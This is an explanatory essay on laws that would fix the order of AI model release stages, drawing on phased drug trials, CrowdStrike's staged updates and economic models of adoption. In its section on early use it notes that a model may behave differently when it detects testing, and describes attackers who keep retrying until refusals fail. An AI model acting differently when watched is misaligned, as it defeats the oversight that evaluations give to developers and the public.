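# Mandating the Order of Deployment Stages for AI Models

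## What it means to fix the order of release

Many laws require a company to get permission before it sells a product, and a smaller number also require it to release the product in a set order. A drug company usually gives a new compound to healthy volunteers before it may give it to patients in larger trials, and it can ask to sell the drug only after those trials. Some regulators want a driverless-car company to run its cars with a trained person on board before it runs them empty. Researchers and officials have proposed similar rules for artificial intelligence, mostly for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence.

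An ordering requirement forbids a developer from starting one release stage before completing a named earlier stage. A stage is a period of use defined by who may use the product, for what, how much, and under what supervision. A gate is the condition the developer must meet to move from one stage to the next.

### The parts of an ordering requirement

For example, a rule might bar developers from offering a medical-advice model to the general public until fifty hospitals have used it for ninety days and reported no serious harm to a patient. This rule has two stages, hospital use and public use, separated by one gate that requires both a length of time and a result. If the rule required only the ninety days, regardless of the result, the gate would be just a waiting period.

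Whoever sets the order of release chooses who bears the first risk, even if the rule never mentions risk. Under the original rule, the first people to get bad advice are hospital patients, who have a doctor between the model and their treatment. If the public went first instead, with the same model and the same ninety days, the first would be people at home with nobody to check the answer, and hospitals would get a product with a track record. The early evidence would also change, because hospitals see fewer cases but know what happened to the patients, while public use produces many conversations and very little follow-up.

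The invented rule would still be hard to apply because it doesn't specify who judges whether the developer has met the condition. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares three options for a similar task, sorting AI systems into tiers of access. Developers can judge themselves, which is fast but leaves the judgment unverified. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which have authority but are coarse and slow to set. The paper recommends the third option, in which an independent body certifies systems against published evaluations. A workable rule also has to specify what happens if the judge does nothing. It could hold the model back until the judge approves, as a new drug stays off the market until the regulator approves it, or it could let the model move to the next stage unless somebody objects.

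Most such rules have exceptions. In medicine, seriously ill patients can sometimes get a drug that is still in trials. For AI, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes no extra restrictions on a model if assessments find it extremely unlikely to pose severe risks to public safety.

Fixing the order of release also involves the power to send a product back a stage. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that drug approval is reversible in practice, because a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can later demand new warnings or take the drug off the market. Anderljung and colleagues want something similar for AI, with developers repeating a light risk assessment every three months or so and keeping the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model on short notice. A cautious regulator that can't send products back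 will probably hold them at the early stages for longer.

All of this assumes that the product in the second stage is the same one that went through the first. That is much less clear for AI than for a drug, which can be identified by its molecule. Carpenter and Ezell note that further training or new software around a model can change what it does and how risky it is, so the fifty hospitals may have tried something rather different from what the public gets.

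### What an ordering requirement is not

A plain licence is a single yes-or-no decision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one version, called "release gate regulation", in which a regulator reviews independent tests and either authorises deployment or asks for more tests, more safeguards or more training. The line between a licence and a mandated stage is not perfectly sharp here, because outside testers are users of a sort. A law creates an early stage if it requires that testers have the model for a defined period before anyone else, but not if it requires only satisfactory test results.

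Carpenter and Ezell use the term approval regulation for a regime that requires experiments and makes a government licence depend on them. Drug law is approval regulation and also fixes an order of release, because people already use the drug in its main experiments. A regime that required only laboratory experiments would be approval regulation without an order of release. Carpenter and Ezell also observe that the main cost of such regimes comes from the experiments done before the agency decides, and the same is presumably true of early stages of release.

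A series of licences does not necessarily set an order of release either. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) imagines a scheme in which Microsoft needs a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI needs one licence to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. This puts the steps of production in order, but customers still get the model all at once.

A fixed delay forbids release until some date, and if the model sits unused until then, nobody learns how it behaves in use. Anderljung and colleagues propose a waiting period during which people do use the model. It would apply to models in which tests have found no severe risk but a good deal of uncertainty remains. Such a model would be released under close monitoring, with limits on passing its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) to high-risk parties. After perhaps twelve months,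 it could move to the lowest risk class, but only if no clear evidence of severe risk had emerged.

A disclosure duty requires a developer to give information to others. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), one European Commission framework requires companies to explain, in a report on the model, why they are going ahead with deployment. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report certain test results to the government until it was repealed in January 2025. A company subject only to this kind of duty could report an alarming result and still release the model immediately.

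A voluntary gradual launch is the hardest case to distinguish from compliance with an ordering requirement, because the two look the same from outside. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it studied possible harms with outside partners. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, treats this as the standard example of staged release. She also describes a less successful one. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days. The difference between voluntary and required staging shows when a competitor releases first, because a developer under no obligation can shorten or skip the early stage.

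An ordering requirement, which moves one model through successive groups of users, also differs from tiered access. Toh and Jain say explicitly that their tiered scheme is not a graduated release. It assigns a model a tier based on what the model can do and what it is for, and the model may stay in that tier permanently.

### The stages an AI model can pass through

Solaiman places AI systems on a gradient of access, from fully closed systems, to systems the developer hosts as a service, to systems anyone can download in full. As access widens, outsiders can examine more of the system and the developer has less control over it. She lists staged release as one level on this gradient, but it is easier to think of as a series of steps through the other levels.

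The table adds two stages that come before any outsider has access. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model before releasing it outside the company, or without releasing it at all. It can include what *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data and evaluating other models. A trusted partner is an organisation that may use a model before the public can. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models.

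| Stage | Who has access | What the developer can still change or withdraw | What people can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The team training the model, and anyone who steals a copy | Everything: it can stop the run, change the data or delete the weights | Test scores on saved part-trained versions; next to nothing about real use |
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and its own automated systems | The model and its permissions, though not the effects of work the model has already done | How the model handles long, real tasks; outsiders learn only what the developer reports |
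| Government or outside testing | CAISI or a similar body, or testers the developer hires | The model, its safeguards and the release date | Whether particular dangerous abilities appear when experts look for them |
| Trusted partners | Selected organisations | Safeguards, usage limits and the list of partners | How the model does in real work at modest scale, among users likely to report faults |
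| General availability | Any customer, through the developer's service | Safeguards, accounts and the service itself | Rare failures, misuse, and uses that nobody planned |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing in copies that others already hold | A great deal for outside researchers, who can take the model apart; little for the developer, who cannot see how people use it |

The table includes training, though it is not really a period of use, because someone can steal a model before its release. That risk is one reason why Anderljung and colleagues consider licences for development as well as deployment. Another is that staff and paid testers often use a model at small scale well before launch, which blurs the boundary between the two. As a parallel, Anderljung and colleagues cite experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States even for test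 flights.

Internal deployment is the stage a rule can most easily miss. Drug companies must send the FDA their trial protocols and results before and during testing, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, but outsiders get no comparable signal when a developer uses a model internally. A rule that applies "before public release" doesn't restrict internal use, though one that applies "before deployment" may. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined how legal texts use the word "deploy" and found that most definitions could cover more than public or commercial release.

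A developer has no technical need to follow the table from top to bottom and could go straight from training to open weights. The usual argument for releasing weights last is that a developer can monitor, limit, patch or shut down a model it hosts but, as Toh and Jain stress, can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded. One technical developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed much the same order, with research papers and the general architecture first, then a hosted service, then the weights.

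### Five kinds of gate

Ordering requirements differ most in what lets a product through.

- Test results: the product moves on when required experiments show that it is safe enough and, for drugs, that it works.
- Operating experience: the product moves on after enough hours, miles or flights without too many failures.
- Size limits: the company may serve only so many customers, or handle only so much money, until a supervisor lifts the cap.
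- Identity of users: vetted users get the product first, as when Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected technology companies because, MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models* reported, it could find software flaws and might exploit them.
- Government preview: a state body gets the product before its wide release, for at most 30 days under the 2026 US executive order that the Brennan Center has analysed.

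Real rules mix these. Stages can also have no clear gate between them. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains of this in the American arrangements, saying that models were held back and then released, and nobody outside knew what would have made them safe enough.

### Where the idea came from

The idea came to AI from medicine. In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* that certain complex and dangerous algorithms should not go on sale without approval from a new federal agency. This is close to a plain licence, although another abstract of the paper mentions "evidence-based pre-market trials". Trials became the main proposal in August 2019, when Mark Nitzberg and Olaf Groth wrote in *Wired* about the algorithms that choose what people see in their news feeds. They argued that these algorithms can change people's preferences, so an FDA-like body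 should run digital clinical trials before a company releases them to billions of users, according to a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Nitzberg directed (*Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms*, 2019). In Harvard Business Review's *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines* (2021), Carissa Véliz asked for randomised controlled trials because predictive algorithms can make their own predictions come true, and a randomised trial helps to separate cause from correlation.

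The clearest case for putting small releases before large ones is *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, a February 2023 essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the Canadian politician Michelle Rempel Garner. Microsoft had just added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and the chatbot had told a reporter that it loved him. Marcus and Rempel Garner wanted AI research to continue but large-scale deployment to wait, as it does for drugs, which move from small trials to larger ones only once regulators have seen enough evidence of safety.

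When pressed for details at a US Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's "prior to widespread deployment" and for an agency that could recall flawed systems, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023). His written answers the next month, *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023), went further and suggested "something analogous to clinical trials" for large deployments. The company would submit a safety case (an argument showing that the system is safe), and outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data. Small research deployments would need little more than registration. Read strictly, the proposal ties the amount of scrutiny to the size of the deployment. It never says that a small deployment has to come first, though the comparison with clinical trials implies it.

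Carpenter and Ezell complained in 2024 that the debate still relied on "vague metaphors" like the comparison to FDA drug approval. The comparison was still in use in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that future models should be released only after they are proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

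## What a small first stage can and cannot reveal

The main argument for making small releases before large ones is that faults will come to light while few people are using the product. How often that happens depends on how rare the fault is and how much use the first stage allows, and can be calculated with fairly simple probability.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose people use a model n times in its first stage without an incident, such as a harmful answer. Let p be the chance that a single use causes an incident. If the uses are independent, the chance of no incidents in n uses is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to exp(−pn) when p is small. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is only 5%. Solving exp(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

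Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, who need to know how likely a disastrous complication could be even if they have not yet seen one in a procedure. The rule works well when n is above 30.

A first stage of 100,000 uses without an incident puts the rate below 3 in 100,000. At a billion uses a day, a rate just under that limit could still mean nearly 30,000 incidents a day. That volume is realistic, since people already send language models billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). To rule out an average of more than one incident a day at a billion daily uses, the first stage would need three billion uses without an incident, the equivalent of three days of full release.

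The 30,000 figure is an upper bound, not a forecast. Developers usually know other things about a model, such as its test results and its predecessors' record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including such knowledge in the estimate, and warns that using a 95% bound in later decisions out of caution may make those decisions worse. A regulator that treated the upper bound as the expected result would reject almost any product after a small trial.

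Developers can also learn more from the same number of queries by measuring near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, even when the actual answer was harmless. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of queries grew, so they could extrapolate to larger numbers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They tested the method over increases of up to a thousandfold. Going from 100,000 uses to a billion is a ten-thousandfold increase, so even the first day of a full release would fall outside that range.

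Angell and colleagues show that asking each question once can miss most of the questions a model would answer harmfully if asked many times. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions in one attempt, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. It also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until they had sampled about 1,000 answers per question, when the order reversed. Because so many attempts take a lot of computing, they also developed a method that needs fewer. They push a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sample from the copy, and then correct for how much likelier it is than the original to give those answers. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

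A developer can find out in a laboratory how a model's answers to a known question vary. It needs real users mainly to ask the questions that its testers didn't think of.

### How likely a fault is to show

The 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the incident rate after a stage with no incidents. Anyone designing a first stage needs the opposite calculation, the chance that an existing fault will show. If each use has probability p of causing an incident and there are u uses a day for T days, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − exp(−puT). The table applies this formula to a fault that causes one incident in a million uses.

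| Uses per day | Expected incidents in 30 days | Chance of at least one in 30 days | Days needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 26% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 95% | 30 |
| 1 million | 30 | Practically 100% | 3 |

A month-long stage misses the fault about three times in four at 10,000 uses a day, but is almost certain to expose it at a million uses a day. The chance of exposing the fault depends only on the total number of uses, so a month at 10,000 a day reveals no more than three days at 100,000. A rule that fixes the length of the first stage but not the amount of use lets the developer choose the more important number.

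An incident also has to reach somebody who recognises it as a fault. If users report only one incident in ten, the effective rate is p/10, and the chance of finding the fault in a month drops from 26% to 3% at 10,000 uses a day, and from near certainty to 95% at a million. This is a reason to start with users who keep good records, even if there are fewer of them.

Once the fault appears, the developer still needs time to find the cause and then repair or withdraw the product. Suppose that takes seven days. At 100 million uses a day, a one-in-a-million fault causes 100 incidents a day, or 700 more incidents over those seven days. At a million uses a day, it causes seven more.

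Together, these figures give a rough estimate of how much harm a first stage prevents. A developer that goes straight to 100 million uses a day should expect about 700 incidents. If it starts with a month at a million uses a day, it should expect about eight, one that exposes the fault and seven during the response. If it starts with a month at 10,000 uses a day, the fault has a 74% chance of reaching the full release undetected, and the expected total is about 520 incidents. The smallest stage therefore prevents only about a quarter of the harm, and everyone outside it still waits a month for the product.

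Common faults are much easier to detect than rare ones in a small first stage. A fault that occurs once in a thousand uses is almost certain to appear on the first day, even if the model is used only 10,000 times that day.

### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that almost any first stage would have caught. Its software runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it also sent out frequent small updates describing new attack techniques, and it did not stage these because they were meant to reach customers quickly.

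CrowdStrike released one of these updates at 04:09 UTC on July 19. It crashed Windows machines that were online and running a recent version of the program. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, or about 109,000 for every minute the update was live. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't yet received it but didn't fix those that had already crashed. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

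If the company had sent the update to 1,000 machines first, it would have had a more than 99.99% chance of seeing at least one crash, even if the update crashed only one machine in a hundred.

The cause of the fault gives less reason to rely on early experience. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), updates of this type could refer to 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. In testing, and in the four such updates released in March and April, the 21st field accepted any value, so the program never tried to read that input. One of the July updates required a specific value, and the program crashed when it tried to read the missing input. CrowdStrike had counted the earlier successes among its reasons for releasing the July updates. But those successes were no evidence about this fault, however many machines had run the earlier updates, because none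 of them had required the program to read the 21st input.

CrowdStrike has since started sending each of these updates to a small "canary" group first and then to a series of wider groups, called rings. After each step, the company collects data for a while before it widens the release or rolls it back.

Microsoft later demanded something similar from security vendors across the industry that join its Microsoft Virus Initiative, a membership programme with a licence agreement. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that the latest version requires members to release updates gradually, use deployment rings and monitor the results. CrowdStrike says it meets all the new standards. This is an ordering requirement that a private company imposes by contract. It is fairly loose, since the announcement gives no minimum ring size or minimum time between rings.

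Microsoft's head of Windows security, David Weston, said that rings guard against "false assumptions" about location, hardware and other factors, according to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*. This works only if the early rings contain a good mix of machines. A ring of the vendor's own computers would catch a crash that affects every machine but could miss one that affects only older hardware.

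Releasing security software in rings leaves machines in the later rings unprotected against a new attack for longer. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024), written after a meeting with vendors that September, says that vendors are responsible for both resilience and "agile, adaptive protection". These aims conflicted little in the July case, since a few hours in a small ring would have been more than enough to reveal the fault. They would conflict much more if a fault took months to appear.

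### When early use misleads

The 3/n rule holds only if the uses are independent and each has the same chance of causing an incident, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, points out. The detection formula needs the same conditions, and real use of an AI model often breaks them. If 100 business customers each run one automated task 1,000 times, the developer can report 100,000 uses but has seen closer to 100 different situations. With n = 100, the upper bound on the incident rate is 3%, a thousand times the 0.003% calculated from 100,000 uses.

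Early users may also differ from later ones. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test and real queries come from the same distribution. They note that data from a beta test (a trial with a limited group of users) can partly correct a mismatch but can't account for changes in use over time. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A fault that occurs once in a million uses among software engineers could therefore be far more common among teenagers who phrase their questions differently. The model may also behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested.

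Slow harms are a separate problem. If a harm takes d days to become visible, only uses in the first T − d days of the stage can produce a visible incident, so the chance of detection becomes 1 − exp(−pu(T − d)). When d is longer than the stage, the chance is zero for any number of users. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be found to harm learning only after schools have come to depend on them. A long waiting period can reveal harms like this that a short stage would miss, even with heavy use.

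Other harms are very small when a system has few users. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) mention AI-driven social media in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, since it may polarise public opinion and so affect people who never use it. In their economic model, the harm to each household grows in proportion to the number of users. A trial with 1% of the population would then cause each household 1% of the harm it would suffer if everyone used the system, which might be too little to measure.

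### One capable attacker

Deliberate misuse by a single skilled person violates all of these conditions. The attacker's attempts aren't independent, because the attacker learns from each failure and may, after a thousand refusals, find a method that works every time. The attacker probably isn't among the early users, particularly if the developer has vetted them, and one who does get in can behave normally until the model is widely available. The harm may stay hidden, since someone who breaks into a computer network has good reason to conceal it. The harm can also grow with the number of users, because once somebody publishes a working method, anyone with access to the model can copy it.

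Sometimes an attacker doesn't need skill. Llama-3.1-8B answered 74% of the harmful questions over 10,000 attempts that just repeated the same wording.

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues don't resolve this problem, because they cover misuse only by people who don't adapt their approach. The average incident rate is also the wrong measure for the worst kinds of misuse, because one success may be a catastrophe. A month without incidents among trusted partners is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe from misuse. Testing by experts who try hard to break the model gives better evidence, but if they fail, that shows only that people with their skill and time didn't succeed.

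### When the delay is worth its cost

A first stage also postpones a product's benefits. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people learn in the meantime and whether they can still act on it.

A hypothetical product brings a benefit of 10 units if it is harmless and a loss of 40 if it is harmful. It has a 10% chance of being harmful, and its release cannot be undone. Releasing it immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. A first stage that uses up a tenth of the benefit but always exposes a harmful product in time raises the expected value to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the stage catches only 26% of harmful products, as in the month at 10,000 uses a day, the expected value is about 5.1, hardly better than with no stage. If the developer could instead withdraw a harmful product after losing only 2 units, immediate release would have an expected value of 8.8, which is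 better than using even the perfect stage.

Acemoglu and Lensman build a much fuller version of this argument. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster, in which the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses and some sectors can't switch back. Let μ be the current probability that a disaster is coming and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is. As time passes without a disaster, people become more optimistic and μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is μλ multiplied by the chance that the sector can't switch back and by the damage and lost output that would follow.

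The best path in this model is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later, starting with the least dangerous sectors. The paper's main example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and that half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back to the old one. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption takes this long partly because the model assumes the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so switching early gains little.

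A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly when the damage it can do is large, because that damage grows with the technology's power and a short delay matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future. If the harm in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth leads to faster adoption instead.

Acemoglu and Lensman also show why the order of adoption matters, not only its speed. Companies ignore some of the harm they cause to others, so they adopt too early, and the most dangerous uses may even come first if they are profitable. A uniform tax across sectors slows adoption but can't change its order, whereas a rule that bars the most dangerous sectors from adopting until a set date can. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule of this kind always improves on leaving companies alone, as long as companies ignore part of the harm in every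 sector. To write such a rule, the regulator needs to know roughly which sectors are the most dangerous.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Early adopters in the model therefore aren't really testing anything, which limits what it can show about small first stages. They defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption, but they also name learning from early use as a subject for later work.

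The economist Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harms only through real use. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds that this generally favours faster adoption, and more so when people can reverse it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary in the journal Economic Policy's own series, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to judge without real deployment.

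Both assumptions seem right for some harms. Experts can test whether a model can help with a cyberattack before anyone outside has access, but nobody can measure its effect on a million pupils before they use it. Even when a harm can only be studied through use, that isn't a reason to give everyone the product at once. In the table above, going from 100,000 to a million uses a day raises the chance of finding the fault only from 95% to nearly 100%, while the expected number of incidents in the month rises tenfold if nobody intervenes.

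Guerreiro and colleagues build these diminishing returns into their model, in which a developer can give a product to a limited number of testers before the full release. If μ₁ is the number of testers and κ the number needed to learn about the harm for certain, the chance of learning is (μ₁/κ)^α, with α below 1. If α is one half, for example, a quarter of κ gives a 50% chance. Under the best policy, the regulator allows full release immediately if it is confident enough about the external harm. Otherwise, it caps the number of testers and uses the results to approve the product or have it withdrawn. The best cap is lower than the number of testers the developer would choose, because the developer ignores most of the harm to other people and is more optimistic about the risk.

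That optimism is also why making developers pay for damage doesn't work well enough in the model, since a developer that honestly expects no harm doesn't expect to pay anything. A tax set in advance could correct for this, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A limit on the number of users works without this knowledge. Liability is weaker still when the damage could exceed what the company can pay. It can also discourage useful products. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% when the law seemed likely to extend product liability.

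These conclusions depend on how the economists set up the problem. In the first version of the same paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough alone, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best result when tests were cheap. In the 2026 version, testing combined with approval reached the best result exactly. The newer model has only one developer, so no rival can gain by releasing first, and the economists evaluate the outcome using the regulator's beliefs about the risk. If the regulator, rather than the developer, is wrong about the risk, the case for the regulator's cap is much weaker.

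Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a release that nobody can reverse. In their model, testing on users then has no value because the results arrive too late to change anything, so the regulator should allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. Irreversibility is a reason to wait in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but only because information arrives there even while nobody is using the technology.

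## Passing on test results: phased drug trials

In drug regulation, whether a product moves forward depends on the results of experiments. The United States built its system slowly, mostly in response to disasters. A 1906 law let federal officials remove bad drugs from sale but, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, gave them no veto over new ones. In 1937 a liquid medicine for throat infections, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. As Salvador recounts in *Certified Safe* (2024), its maker had checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the toxicity. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale. A company could start selling if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress ended this automatic permission and required companies to show that a drug works.

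### From animals to patients

A company first tests a new compound on cells and animals to find out which doses are toxic and how much a person might safely take. It then sends the FDA the results, along with manufacturing details and a plan for the first human trial. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, the company can begin the trial, provided an ethics committee has approved it. Since December 2022, the law has let companies use other evidence, such as computer models and tests on human cells, in place of animal data.

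Success in animals is weak evidence that a drug will help people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review, covered 1,257 studies of treatments for sudden injuries in rodents and found signs that 20% had led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs whose outcomes the reviewers could classify, only three were approved as new drugs for the use tested, and another 29 had approval for something else. Animal tests can keep obviously toxic drugs from reaching the first volunteers, but they don't establish whether a drug works in people.

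| Stage | Usual participants | Main purpose | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers | Find side effects and a tolerable range of doses | The company has a dose it can try in patients |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Get first evidence that the drug works, and choose a dose | The company decides whether the results justify a large trial |
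| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Measure benefits and harms, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment | The trial reaches its planned end, or stops early because of clear harm or benefit |
| Marketing application | No new participants | Let the FDA review all the evidence, usually in 6 to 10 months | The FDA approves or refuses |
| Phase 4 | Patients using the drug after approval | Look for rare or slow harms and study groups that earlier trials left out | The company reports the results, while sales continue |

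The law requires much less of this than the table suggests. The statute forbids sale until the company has shown that the drug is safe and provided "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that it is effective. The three phases come from an FDA regulation, which describes how companies generally divide their trials and allows the phases to overlap. Companies can run a late phase 1 trial alongside an early phase 2 trial, according to *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*, a review of drug testing. The numbers of participants are typical ranges, not minimums. Trials of cancer drugs often skip healthy volunteers, because many of these drugs are too toxic to give to people who don't need them.

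When a company first asks to test a drug in people, it must wait up to 30 days while the FDA reviews its application. It can start later trials under the same application once it has sent the FDA the new plan and an ethics committee has approved it. Salvador mistakenly writes that the FDA must approve each phase through such a review. The FDA can stop any of these trials by ordering a clinical hold, for instance if the plan for a phase 3 trial clearly cannot answer the question the trial is meant to answer.

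A drug trial goes ahead unless the FDA objects, but a drug cannot be sold until the FDA approves it. This seems a sensible way to use a limited staff, since a first trial exposes a few dozen people to the drug and selling it may expose millions. An AI regulator could do the same by letting small releases proceed after a short notice period and requiring an explicit decision for large ones.

Strictly speaking, the only order American drug law requires is that human trials come before sale. The trials themselves follow a sequence because the FDA can halt them and because companies don't want to pay for a huge trial of the wrong dose.

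### How many drugs get through

The best recent figures come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from the data company Citeline. It covers 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023, each testing one drug for one disease. Of the programmes in phase 1, 47.3% went on to the next stage. The figure was 28.0% in phase 2, 55.0% in phase 3 and 91.8% for marketing applications. Multiplying the four gives an overall success rate of 6.7%.

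Out of 1,000 programmes that enter phase 1, about 473 would therefore reach phase 2, 132 would reach phase 3, 73 would apply for FDA approval and 67 would receive it. About 868 would stop before a phase 3 trial, which is a good argument for starting with small trials. Only about six of the 933 failures would come at the FDA's final decision.

The FDA's veto still matters. Companies abandon weak drugs partly because they expect the agency to refuse them. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a company has a reason to test more when the regulator's standard is higher than its own. They also note that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company depends on the FDA's goodwill for its next approval. A frontier AI developer that regularly releases new models would have a similar incentive if it expected to need permission for each one.

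The pass rates also depend on more than safety and effectiveness. Companies drop drugs that work but face too much competition, and they have changed what they test for in each phase. According to Chancellor, the share of programmes passing phase 1 fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23, largely because companies now look for early signs of effectiveness in that phase and stop programmes sooner. The overall rate also varies by field, from 4.5% for respiratory diseases to 19.1% for blood diseases.

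More recently, the IQVIA Institute, part of a company that sells data and runs trials for drug companies, reported in its annual review, *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), that success rates were holding steady but the process was getting slower. The median time for all clinical development reached 10 years in 2025, and the gaps between trials grew by three months. Ten years is a long time to withhold a drug that works, and an AI model would be obsolete long before a process of that length finished.

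### Patients who get the drug early

Expanded access lets a doctor give an unapproved drug to a seriously ill patient who has no comparable treatment and can't join a trial. The FDA must find that the possible benefit justifies the risk and that providing the drug won't interfere with its trials. It requires more evidence when more people will take the drug. For a single patient, it is enough that the drug is probably no more dangerous than the disease. For widespread use in a serious disease, the agency normally requires results from phase 3, or compelling results from phase 2. Under a separate 2018 law, patients with life-threatening diseases don't need the FDA's permission to take a drug that has completed phase 1, if the company agrees to supply it.

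These patients get the drug out of order, but the company still can't sell it generally until it finishes the usual trials. Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, changes the order for everyone. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease once trials show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. Tumour shrinkage, for example, may stand in for longer survival. The company must then run a confirming trial while it sells the drug, and the FDA can withdraw approval if that trial fails.

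Surrogate endpoints are common in regular approvals too. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a JAMA study which found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals that expanded a drug's uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints. The researchers worried that the FDA used accelerated approval too little. A regular approval doesn't carry the same duty to confirm the benefit, so a drug can go through the whole sequence without anyone establishing that patients live longer.

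Confirming trials have often been late. In September 2022 the US health department's inspector general counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirming trials, and 35 of these had trials past their original completion dates. Companies have also been slow to complete other studies after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later the companies had fulfilled 26 of those promises and submitted another eight for review. Even when companies finish trials, the full results don't always become public.

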